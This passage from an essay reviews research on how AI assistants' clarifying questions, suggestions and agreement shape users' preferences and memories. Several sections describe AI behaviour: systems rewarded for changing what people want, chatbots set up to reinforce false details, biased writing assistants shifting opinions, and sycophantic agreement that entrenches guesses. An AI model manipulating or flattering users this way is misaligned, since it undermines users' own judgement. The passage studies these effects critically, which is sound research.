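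Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's comparison with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". A witness is like the first umpire, because a real event happened and the witness may misjudge it. Tversky and Thaler thought the research on preferences fitted the third umpire, whose call makes the pitch what it is.

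One of the experiments Slovic reviews shows why. People considered two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% chose that one. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. We have no more reason to trust one method than the other to show what people really prefer.

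### What people build preferences from

In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published an article on eliciting values, subtitled "Is There Anything in There?" He thought that people hold fairly general values and use them to work out what a particular thing is worth when somebody asks. His *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (2006) divided the task into four parts: specifying the question, understanding its terms, working out a value for that question from more basic ones, and expressing the value in public. The son has to do all of this when an assistant asks him about venues, and he may go wrong at any point, for instance by taking "garden party" to mean his own garden.

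James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne similarly argued in *Constructive consumer choice processes* (1998) that shoppers build their preferences from what they come across while choosing, rather than retrieving finished ones from memory. Slovic lists some of the ways people do this. They start from a number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, ignore whatever the options have in common, or think up new points in favour of the option they already lean towards. These shortcuts save effort, but they make the resulting preference depend on the form of the question.

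*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages in making a choice: a person evaluates the options in several separate ways, weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. The son might judge each venue by whether his mother's oldest friends can get there, whether she would enjoy it, and what it costs. A question can affect any stage. Mentioning that the rooftop has no lift changes one of his evaluations. Asking "What matters most to her?" may change the weights. Labelling an option "(Recommended)" can sway his decision without giving him anything new to evaluate or weigh.

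So the objection about witnesses is only partly right. The son may have no wish about rooftops, but he knew before the assistant asked anything that his mother tires easily and that she cried with happiness at her sister's surprise party. A careless question can lead him to overlook this. Even a preference he forms during the conversation can therefore fit what he knows and cares about well or badly.

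What the son knows and cares about may still not settle his choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferential gap" for cases where a person neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. If a rooftop would delight his mother and lunch at home would let her housebound brother come, the son may be unable to rank the two. If an assistant insists on an answer, it will probably get one, but the answer may depend on little more than how it asked.

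### The case for helping people form preferences

If people build preferences in response to questions, an assistant could try to help them do it well instead of trying to avoid influencing them. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended this in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993) for surveys that ask people how much they would pay for environmental improvements such as cleaner water. Few people have a price for a wetland in mind, so they argued that survey designers should see themselves as architects helping people build a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one.

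*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) makes the same case for AI assistants. It objects that developers design assistants for expert users, who can answer any question about what they want. Someone buying his first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, although it affects where he can walk safely. It is useless to ask him which depth he prefers or to wait for him to bring it up. If the assistant doesn't mention lug depth for fear of influencing him, he may not learn that it matters until he is on a wet slope.

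They use a scheme from economics to sort a product's features into three kinds, based on what buyers need in order to judge them. Each kind calls for a different action.

| Kind of feature | What the user lacks | What the assistant should do | Birthday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing, he can answer if asked | Ask a clarifying question | How much he can spend |
| Experience | A concrete case to react to | Show examples | How formal the room should feel |
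| Credence | Knowledge of the subject | Explain | Whether the venue needs a licence for live music |

The same feature can be of different kinds for different people. A professional musician could probably answer the question about the licence at once.

To test the scheme, Saracay and colleagues had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. In each of ten rounds, people saw a question about one feature, such as the neckline or the material, and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions without help. People went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of those where they asked for an explanation.

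These figures show that people often know they can't answer yet, which is a good reason to let them say so. They are weaker evidence that the help produced real preferences, because the researchers counted any answer that wasn't blank. Some people will take a side on a law that doesn't exist, so a written answer about necklines may not mean much either. The researchers also didn't test whether different examples would have led people to different preferences. In the study's favour, people could still leave the answer blank after getting help, and they did in 15% to 25% of cases.

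The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which an assistant talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. Another language model plays the shopper and picks one. The pair succeeds only if the shopper picks the right item, so the assistant has to find it and teach the shopper enough to recognise it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when the researchers gave it all of the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. None of the five models did better than 56% in any catalogue, though newer models have since overtaken them. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but they did not volunteer explanations of technical features, and they often described examples by repeating what the shopper had already said. When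 the researchers replaced these descriptions with full ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Shoppers who knew all their own preferences and saw complete descriptions also picked the right item more often than the assistants ranked it first, so a well-informed user may judge the shortlist better than the assistant that drew it up.

This is a strong argument for informing users, but the test cannot show whether an assistant has led them. Each simulated shopper has a target item, which is the last thing a real customer bought or rated highly. The shopper starts out aware of only some features and learns about others during the conversation. The target determines which value the shopper prefers for each feature. If the target is a black sweater, a shopper who learns to care about colour will want black.

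The target therefore fixes the right answer before the conversation starts, as the film does in research on witnesses, and with it what counts as a good construction. An assistant cannot talk the shopper into wanting a blue sweater, because the shopper can only form preferences that match the target. "You'd like it in blue, wouldn't you?" would presumably work as well as "What colour would you like?", since both raise the subject of colour. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people may revise their preferences, whereas their shoppers never do. A fixed target makes it possible to score the conversations, but it removes the difficulty in the son's case, where nobody can look up the party he was going to choose.

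### When an assistant gains by changing what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a system's actions can change what people want. In the usual mathematical model, a system in state *s* takes an action *a*, moves to a new state *s′*, and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that represents how much the person likes the result. The paper adds a variable *θ* for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*; *θ*), and the system's actions can change *θ* as well as *s*.

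The designer now has to decide whose judgement counts. Writing *θ*₀ for the person's state of mind at the start and *θ*₁ for his state of mind at the end, two obvious ways to score a whole conversation are:

- by the earlier preference: *U*₀ = the sum of *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*; *θ*₀) over all steps
- by the later preference: *U*₁ = the sum of *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*; *θ*₁) over all steps

Suppose the son vaguely pictures lunch at home. An open prompt doesn't change his preference, but the question that recommends a rooftop party makes him prefer the party. The questions themselves score zero, and he rates the two plans as follows.

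| | Lunch at home | Rooftop party |
|---|---|---|
| His rating before the leading question (*θ*₀) | 6 | 3 |
| His rating after it (*θ*₁) | 4 | 9 |

If developers score the assistant on his final satisfaction, it can earn at most 6 points after an open prompt, by arranging lunch at home. It can earn 9 if it asks the leading question, wins him over, and books the rooftop. Asking the leading question raises the average score above 6 even if it rarely works. If it wins him over one time in ten, and the assistant arranges lunch at home the other nine times, the average is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.3. If developers scored the assistant on his earlier preference instead, the rooftop would earn only 3, and the assistant would gain nothing by asking the leading question.

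The assistant doesn't need to intend any of this. If developers train it on the ratings users give afterwards, training will favour questions that tend to precede high ratings. Carroll and colleagues think that a common way of training language models, in which people compare finished answers, resembles scoring by the later preference. They think this may help explain why models flatter people. Their examples, which are as simple as the one above, prove that such an incentive can exist, but not how strongly it affects any real assistant.

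Scoring each step by how the person feels at that moment doesn't remove the incentive to change their preferences. In one of their examples, Bob gives −100 to the first conspiracy theory a system shows him, but it turns him into a believer, and he gives +100 to each one after that. The total over *n* recommendations is 100 × (*n* − 2), which is positive from the third recommendation on. Limiting a system to immediate rewards would prevent this, but could encourage clickbait, which pleases people at once but reduces their trust later.

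The birthday numbers also fit a different story. If the assistant, instead of asking a leading question, had truthfully told the son that ordinary people can hire a rooftop for an evening, he might still have moved from the first row of the table to the second. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a new story can make the same influence seem welcome without changing the mathematics. A formula that uses only these ratings therefore gives the same result whether the assistant informed the son's preference or manufactured it.

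### Five standards that fall short

An assistant could try to match what the user wanted before the conversation, the standard closest to what police interviewers try to protect. This standard gives no guidance when the user had no earlier preference, and it can hold users to preferences they formed without knowing the alternatives. The son, for example, may have wanted lunch at home only because he had never heard of hiring a rooftop. Carroll and colleagues give the more serious example of a therapy chatbot that keeps to a patient's initial preferences, and so encourages unhealthy thoughts that he might otherwise have come to question.

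A more flexible version compares the user's preferences with how they would have changed without the system. For recommender systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as video platforms, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests treating changes that would have happened anyway as safe and penalising others. But nobody can observe what a user would have wanted without the system. The son might never have learned about rooftops without the assistant, so here too, useful information could count as interference.

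Going by the later preference would allow for what users learn, but it would also justify successful manipulation. In another example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, and she ends up happily eating fast food. Judged by her final preference, everything the assistant did was right, although it would have horrified her at the start.

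Carroll and colleagues also try giving each version of the person a veto. The system may act only if every version would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Suppose the son would have made lunch at home without any help. His earlier self gives the rooftop 3 and lunch 6, so he would veto the rooftop, and the assistant gains nothing by asking the leading question. But the assistant also couldn't book the rooftop after honestly telling him about it, since his uninformed self would still object. All eight ways of scoring a system that the researchers compare, including this one, either encourage unwanted influence or are too cautious to be of much use.

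Endorsement on reflection seems more promising because it can separate ignorance from considered judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss aiming for informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if he knew more and thought harder. This deals well with a son who merely deferred to the label, since he might well drop the rooftop on learning how little the assistant had to go on. It works less well when incompatible preferences would both survive reflection. Suppose one question leads him to the rooftop, and he remembers how much his mother loves a view, while another leads him to the garden, and he remembers her roses. Either way he has all the facts, thinks it over and is content, but his choice depends on which question he was asked.

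Reflection can even strengthen a preference that the question created. In one of the choice-blindness experiments, people's opinions shifted further towards a planted answer when they had argued for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people's values can change for reasons unrelated to knowing more. People may drift towards new values, adopt them deliberately or adapt to oppressive surroundings, so their later values aren't necessarily better informed than their earlier ones.

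Stability across balanced wordings is easier to check, because it requires only that the user would give the same answer to a differently worded question. Ghafouri and colleagues use this kind of consistency to test the ratings that developers train models on. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Unstable answers therefore don't simply cancel out. But the remaining raters may also have held different views from those removed, so the new verdicts are not necessarily closer to what people in general think.

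An answer can also be stable and still mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and no consistency check would reveal the difference. The son might say every time he is asked that his mother wants a quiet party, meaning few guests, while the assistant plans one without music. Rewording the question or reordering the three venues also leaves in place the assumption that there will be a party.

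An unstable answer does not prove that the person has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one option in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it and think of different good reasons each time. Stability is useful evidence that the question did not produce the answer, but defining faithful answers as stable ones would rule out many honest answers.

Asking whether a user consented means looking at how he came to a preference rather than at what he prefers. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that people have preferences about their own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would welcome a system that helped him enjoy them. A recovering gambler would not welcome one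 that made him enjoy betting again. People also care how their preferences change, and may be glad to learn something new but object to being manipulated. Ashton and Franklin therefore propose that a system should tell users how a recommendation might change them and ask whether they mind.

Unlike the others, this standard accounts for users who want to be influenced. A son who says "Surprise me, I'm out of ideas" has invited the assistant to influence him, and it would be silly to treat its suggestions as contamination. But Ashton and Franklin themselves raise a counterexample in which a system first changes what the user wants to want, and then changes his preferences with his full approval. They believe these higher-order preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but they don't know how hard it would be to shift them.

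An assistant's request for consent is itself a question, and a user who taps "yes" when asked "Would you like my expert recommendation?" may be agreeing only to be polite. He also doesn't know what he is agreeing to. He has given the assistant permission to suggest ideas, but not to steer him towards a particular rooftop, and to warn him properly it would first have to predict how its suggestion will affect him.

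### Judging how the preference came about

Each of the five standards fails in some cases, but they don't all fail in the same ones. A user may approve of having been manipulated into a preference, then abandon it on reflection. A preference that survives reflection may still change with the wording of the question. Together the standards can provide evidence, but they can't replace an independent record like the film used to check a witness's account, which doesn't exist for preferences.

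Slovic writes that when analysts help people make difficult decisions, truth "ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome", and that the process should be open, logical and free of anything arbitrary. He also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about doctors who inform patients and then leave the decision to them. If a patient's preference forms while the doctor is explaining the options, the doctor cannot claim to have had no influence on it. MacLean concludes that doctors should accept that they are helping to shape the preference, and shape it deliberately but without dominating the patient. MacLean gives no simple rules for doing this.

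Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that AI developers should aim for the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy a user's preferences, which may be incomplete or still changing. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When the options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It leaves room for the person's values to change but doesn't manipulate them. This arguably brings back the original problem, since somebody still has to define manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and think society should settle the standards collectively.

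For clarifying questions, at least, we can define faithfulness more specifically by what changed the user's mind. "The rooftop has a cover in case of rain" gives the son a reason he can check and weigh, and it would be just as true if the assistant favoured the garden, whereas a bare "(Recommended)" gives him no such reason. On this view, an elicitation is faithful to the extent that the user's answer comes from facts and his own values rather than from the assistant's choice of wording, order or labels.

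True statements can still mislead if the assistant selects them to favour one option. A test that checked only whether each reason was sound would not catch an assistant that mentioned the view but left out the six flights of stairs. The assistant therefore has to be even-handed in what it tells the user as well as in how it asks. It cannot tell him everything, and any selection will have some effect, so faithfulness in this sense is a matter of degree and the practical tests for it can only be approximate.

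Under this standard, the methods for questioning witnesses still apply to what the son already knows about his mother. The assistant should draw that out with as little suggestion as a good interviewer would use. The son may need facts about what venues cost or allow, and withholding them would not make his answer any more his own. Asking for a free account first makes sense even if he turns out to have no view about the venue, because it records what he thought before the assistant added anything. If he begins with "Lunch at home, probably, she hates fuss" and later chooses the rooftop, the assistant can see the change and ask what caused it. He may say he hadn't known a rooftop could be so private, or that he chose it because the assistant recommended it.

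## What do assistants' questions do to the people who answer them?

Misleading questions from a chatbot can distort what people remember, and they distort it more when the chatbot also agrees with the answers. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security film of an armed robbery. A control group then went straight to a memory test. Everyone else first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the five was about a security camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. People answered the questions on an online form, with a chatbot that followed the same script, or with a generative chatbot that asked the same questions but used a language model to reply to each answer.

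| | False details reported straight afterwards (share of five) | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The researchers had instructed the generative chatbot to agree with and reinforce people's answers. When someone said there was a camera, it told them they were correct, mentioned the robbers' car again, suggested that the camera had filmed it, and praised their attention to detail. The 36.4% figure therefore doesn't show what happens when an ordinary assistant asks an ordinary question.

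The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the ten-point difference between them probably came from the replies. The scripted chatbot didn't mislead people significantly more than the online form did, which suggests that a question is not much more dangerous when a chatbot asks it. The replies combined agreement, praise, repetition and new false details, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Loftus, who worked on the experiment, said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that anyone who gives people feedback on their answers will affect them.

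After a week, the gap in errors between people who had talked to the generative chatbot and the control group had narrowed from about 26 points to 16, because the control group made nearly twice as many errors as before. The first memory test may have introduced some of the false details to the control group. People who had talked to the generative chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than people in the control group.

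A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that a conversation misleads people more than a text does. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read a news article and then either read an AI's summary of it, discuss it with a chatbot, or do neither. Some of the summaries and chatbots mixed false points with true ones. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people who read the misleading summary did only slightly worse than those who read no summary, and the difference could have been due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, and the chatbot had been deliberately set up to mislead.

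A chatbot that asks about an event without adding false details can help people remember it. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 people a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third answered a scripted chatbot's questions about it, a third answered a human interviewer's, and a third did neither. The chatbot combined open prompts with closed questions, following police guidance on first accounts. A week later, everyone had a full interview in person. Those who had used the chatbot recalled 56.7 correct details on average, compared with 52.5 for those who had spoken to a person and 38.2 for those who had given no early account. The chatbot group made about as many errors as the group that had given no early account.

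All three experiments tested memory. There is no record to compare a preference with, so researchers have had to study other things, such as how carefully people check a plan after answering questions about it.

### Fewer checks after answering questions

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, planning a night in New York or finding an apartment in Chicago. Half answered two clarifying questions before getting a recommendation, and the other half got one straight away.

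Each task came with fixed requirements and left three preferences open. In one, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week, and could either fit it himself or have someone else do it. In each question, the assistant offered two options, gave an advantage and a drawback of each, and recommended neither. Everyone saw three recommendations prepared in advance, two of which broke a requirement. For example, someone who had said he would fit the lock himself might see one that he could fit but that would take two weeks to arrive.

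| | No questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| – when it was correct | 61% | 76% |
| – when it contained an error | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading it | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Asked for a change because of a personal preference | 19% | 11% |
| Pointed out the error, when there was one | 38% | 30% (difference not significant) |

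Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct recommendations and by 13 for faulty ones. The questions made people more willing to accept recommendations, but hardly better at telling good ones from bad ones.

Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable, because recommendations fit people better after they had answered questions. When people had answered none, the researchers' program set all three open preferences at random, so someone with a view on each would have got everything he wanted only one time in eight. After two questions, the program set only one preference at random, and he would have got everything one time in two. Better fit may also explain part of the rise in acceptance of faulty recommendations, since people who missed the error could still reject a recommendation that didn't match their preferences.

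The better evidence that people checked less comes from within the group that had answered questions. They accepted the recommendation 60% of the time and pointed out the error 23% of the time when the error was in a part of the plan that a question had covered, compared with 43% and 37% when it was in the part that no question had covered. Answering a question about who would fit the lock seems to have made people less likely to check when the lock would arrive.

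Zheng and colleagues give two possible reasons. The exchange may have made people feel the matter was settled, or they may have seen their own choice in the text and read no further. The experiment can't distinguish between these, because the parts the questions covered also matched what people had asked for. The distinction matters little for users of real assistants, which normally use the answers to the questions they ask.

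People who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and saw less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7), although they didn't trust it significantly more. They may have spent less time reading simply because they had already thought about the options and could read about them faster. Across both groups, people left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they later said they had spotted the problem.

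Nobody in the experiment had to live with the lock or the apartment, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money. Still, 143 of the 180 said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI in daily life.

This experiment measured scrutiny and can't show that a question created a preference. Zheng and colleagues didn't vary the wording of their questions to see whether people's choices would change, or ask people later whether they still wanted what they had chosen. But the results suggest that a preference created by a question would be hard to catch afterwards. If a question led the son to choose a rooftop, he would be less likely to re-examine the venue than any other part of the plan. Balanced wording may not prevent this lack of scrutiny, because the questions in the experiment were already balanced.

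### When a chatbot says what someone meant

An assistant could try to catch mistakes by telling the user how it understood him and asking whether that is right, much as police interviewers do at the end of an interview. Survey researchers have tested this kind of check and found that people say "yes" too easily.

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 people. Some of them answered survey questions in their own words, and a chatbot then told them which category it had put their answer in and asked them to confirm it. They confirmed 92% to 96% of the categories, depending on the question, but human coders who read a sample of the same answers agreed with only 61% to 91%. The gap was small for whether people thought the economy was doing well or badly (96% against 91%) but large for where they got their news (93% against 61%).

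People know what they meant better than a coder does, so some of those extra confirmations were probably right. But respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders thought it applied to between 10% and 40% of answers. Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence, which seems at least partly correct. The chatbot used a model from the GPT-3 family, long out of date by 2026. A newer model would presumably misread fewer answers, but people might be just as willing to confirm its remaining mistakes.

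When an assistant asks "So you'd like a rooftop party, is that right?", the son's "yes" is weak evidence if he would also have said "yes" to a slightly wrong summary. The error may often be small, since people who rejected the chatbot's category tended to choose a similar one, such as inflation instead of jobs. In another part of the experiment, the chatbot asked people to elaborate rather than confirm. Their answers became more detailed and informative, but they enjoyed the survey slightly less.

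### Explaining an answer to an AI interviewer

Asking someone to say more is the safest kind of follow-up in a police interview, but it may still change a preference. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, asked 2,243 Americans about immigration and tariffs. Some chose a position on a seven-point scale and then explained it to an AI interviewer instructed not to lead them or put words in their mouths. Later in the survey, they answered the same questions again.

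People who had talked to the AI were more likely to change their answer than people who had only used the scale, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. They also moved away from the middle of the scale, by an average of 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. This is a very small effect, equivalent to one person in 16 on immigration, or one in 22 on tariffs, moving one step towards the nearer end of the scale.

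The AI may have had little to do with it. A fixed written question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", moved people outwards by 0.057 and 0.024, although these shifts could be due to chance. People who give reasons for an answer may become a little surer of it. The same may have happened, more strongly, in the choice-blindness experiment where people argued for political answers they had never given.

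Holding the AI interview first made a larger difference. People who discussed immigration with the AI before using the scale were 0.35 of a point more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay than people who used the scale first. There was no such difference for tariffs. The interview could have drawn out considerations that people would otherwise have forgotten, or it could have steered their answers, and Austin and colleagues say that researchers have no clear way to decide which answer is the "true" attitude. An assistant that starts with an open conversation is therefore likely to have some influence on what users say they want, even if it never asks a leading question. How much it would affect a choice of venue is unknown, since people's views on immigration are usually older and firmer than their views on rooftop venues.

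### Suggestions that finish the user's sentence

The clearest evidence that an AI's suggestions can change what people think comes from writing tools rather than from questions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

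*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, extended this to several political issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Science News reported the results in March 2026 in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In its account, one participant began a sentence about the death penalty with "In my view", and the AI suggested ending it by saying that the penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. It also reported that people who had seen biased suggestions were afterwards almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written without them. The people who saw biased suggestions included some who had accepted none.

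About three-quarters of the people who had used the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Naaman told Scientific American that the researchers had warned people about the bias, before or after they wrote, and that "nothing helped". A user's impression that an AI is neutral is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't influenced them. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), for example, rated their AI interviewer as clear and impartial, but it may still have influenced their views.

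Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that researchers think the suggestions persuade people partly because people write the biased views themselves. In their experiments, the suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments. But writing the views can't be the whole explanation if people who accepted no suggestions also shifted. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another possible explanation. People writing with an opinionated AI stopped searching their memories for ideas and started evaluating and elaborating on what the AI suggested, so someone can reject every suggestion and still spend the whole time thinking about the AI's ideas instead of their own.

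A list of three venues could have the same effect. If the son had asked himself what his mother would enjoy, he might have remembered her home town, but given the list, he compares a rooftop with a garden. This is only an analogy, because nobody in these experiments was answering a clarifying question.

The experiments also don't separate informing people from creating a preference. "Because it violates the Eighth Amendment" is an argument, and someone who had never considered it might reasonably change his mind. But the AI gave arguments for only one side, like an assistant that mentions the rooftop's view but not its stairs.

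### How agreement can entrench a tentative answer

Most of this evidence concerns what an assistant does before the user answers. The replies in Chan and colleagues' experiment suggest that what it says afterwards may matter as much. Language models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

A model's sycophancy depends partly on how the user phrases things. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same content written in different forms, using other language models to score the replies. Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements of the same claim scored 24 percentage points higher. Among statements, sycophancy was lowest for plain ones, higher for those beginning "I believe" and highest for those beginning "I am convinced". Models were also more sycophantic about hobbies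 and social relationships than about medical topics.

Together with evidence on how people respond to agreement, this suggests how a clarifying question could harden a guess. Suppose the son has no view about the venue and picks the rooftop:

1. The assistant receives his choice as a plain statement. He may have hesitated for a minute, but a click on a list doesn't show this.
2. Since he has made a statement instead of asking a question, the assistant is more likely to agree, perhaps with "Great choice, she'll love the view."
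3. The son takes this as a sign that he chose well, and next time he writes, "We're definitely doing the rooftop."
4. He now sounds convinced, so the assistant is even less likely to mention the stairs.

The UK AISI research supports the second and fourth steps, but only for single messages the researchers wrote and for models that have since been replaced. It involved no users, so support for the third step has to come from elsewhere.

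*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) bears on that step, although it is about moral judgements. In one of its experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in conflicts where most outsiders would have blamed them. Those who then read a reply from an AI that took their side thought themselves more in the right than those who read a reply that didn't. The effect was about half as large when people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. However, the replies in the comparison group reflected the view that the person was wrong, so part of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than agreement raising it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing an agreeable AI with a neutral one, but it is about a different question,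 how people experience talking to each other.

Agreement can also entrench an answer just by giving people no reason to reconsider it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed, and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. It makes sense to keep an answer that someone has just confirmed, but if the son's answer was a guess, a doubt from the assistant might have made him consider whether he meant it.

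There is good evidence that sycophancy does not always push people further in the direction they were leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on decisions in 30 settings. The advice was sycophantic, yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the advice and discounted the flattery they expected on average, although an unusually flattering reply could still sway them.

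These results may be compatible. Advice that flatters someone can still contain facts he didn't know, and those facts may make his view more moderate. "Great choice!" contains no facts to offset the flattery. If this is right, an assistant that agrees with the son but also gives him information about rooftops may do less harm than one that only praises his choice. Nobody seems to have tested this for preferences.

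Agreement isn't a fault in itself. If the son wants a rooftop, the assistant should help him get one, and questioning every choice would be tiresome. The UK AISI researchers found a milder remedy. A model became less sycophantic when it first rewrote the user's statement as a question, and this worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. The son's "We're having a rooftop party" would become "Would a rooftop party suit her?", which gives the assistant a chance to mention the stairs.

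### The experiment that is missing

In the most useful experiment, researchers would randomly give some users leading clarifying questions and others open ones, then later ask everyone whether they still wanted what they had chosen. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) has the closest design. It concerns the human judgements that developers use to train AI systems. In one experiment, people compared two paths through a task, and the groups differed only in the question they answered. The researchers chose "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage answers that fit one mathematical model of preference, and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage answers that fit another.

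Unlike the other experiments on assistants, that design isolates the effect of the question. But neither of the two questions is an open prompt, and they are about different things, so someone could truthfully answer them differently. The researchers were also trying to change how people expressed their preferences in a task, whereas the worry about the rooftop is that the son may go on wanting it.

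Without such an experiment, the best clues about whether planted preferences last come from studies of choice blindness, and their results conflict. Recommending a rooftop is less drastic than secretly swapping someone's choice, but an assistant may ask leading questions many times a day, and no experimenter tells the user afterwards what happened.

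## Can language models keep to open, non-leading questions?

Language models can write open questions when shown examples, but they have done much worse at keeping to them through a whole conversation. The best evidence comes from psychologists who had models act as investigative interviewers, though all the models they tested are older than today's assistants.

In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed 78 children aged six to eight a short video of a man and a child taking photographs. Untrained students then interviewed 38 of the children by video call. For the other 40, a researcher typed each answer into ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and read out the model's next question. The students and the model had the same instructions, which included always trying to use open questions.

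| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Untrained students |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per interview | about 11 | about 23 |
| Share of questions of a recommended type | 29% | 27% |
| Different correct details per interview | 8.5 | 7.5 (difference not significant) |
| Different correct details per question | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The 29% includes directive questions such as "What did they photograph?", which the researchers counted as recommended. Only one of the model's 435 questions was an open prompt like "Tell me about his hat", and 63% were closed. The students asked 872 questions, 27 of which were open prompts.

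The model got more information per question partly because it stopped early. Children tend to report what comes easily first, and the model often ended the interview once a child had said something about the video. It also asked fewer repeated or irrelevant questions, under 2% compared with about 15% for the students. The children may also have benefited from the delay while the researcher typed, which gave them almost nine seconds to think between questions instead of three or four.

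### Writing the next question

In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models can write a good question and whether they can conduct an interview. In the written test, GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 read 100 excerpts from interviews about suspected child abuse and wrote the next question for each. Sixty psychologists and 60 other people each did the same for half of the excerpts.

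| | Invitations | Option-posing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 5.4% | 31.4% |
| Other people | 4.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, same instructions as the people | 10.2% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, adapted instructions | 67.8% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2, same instructions as the people | 0.5% | 74.1% |
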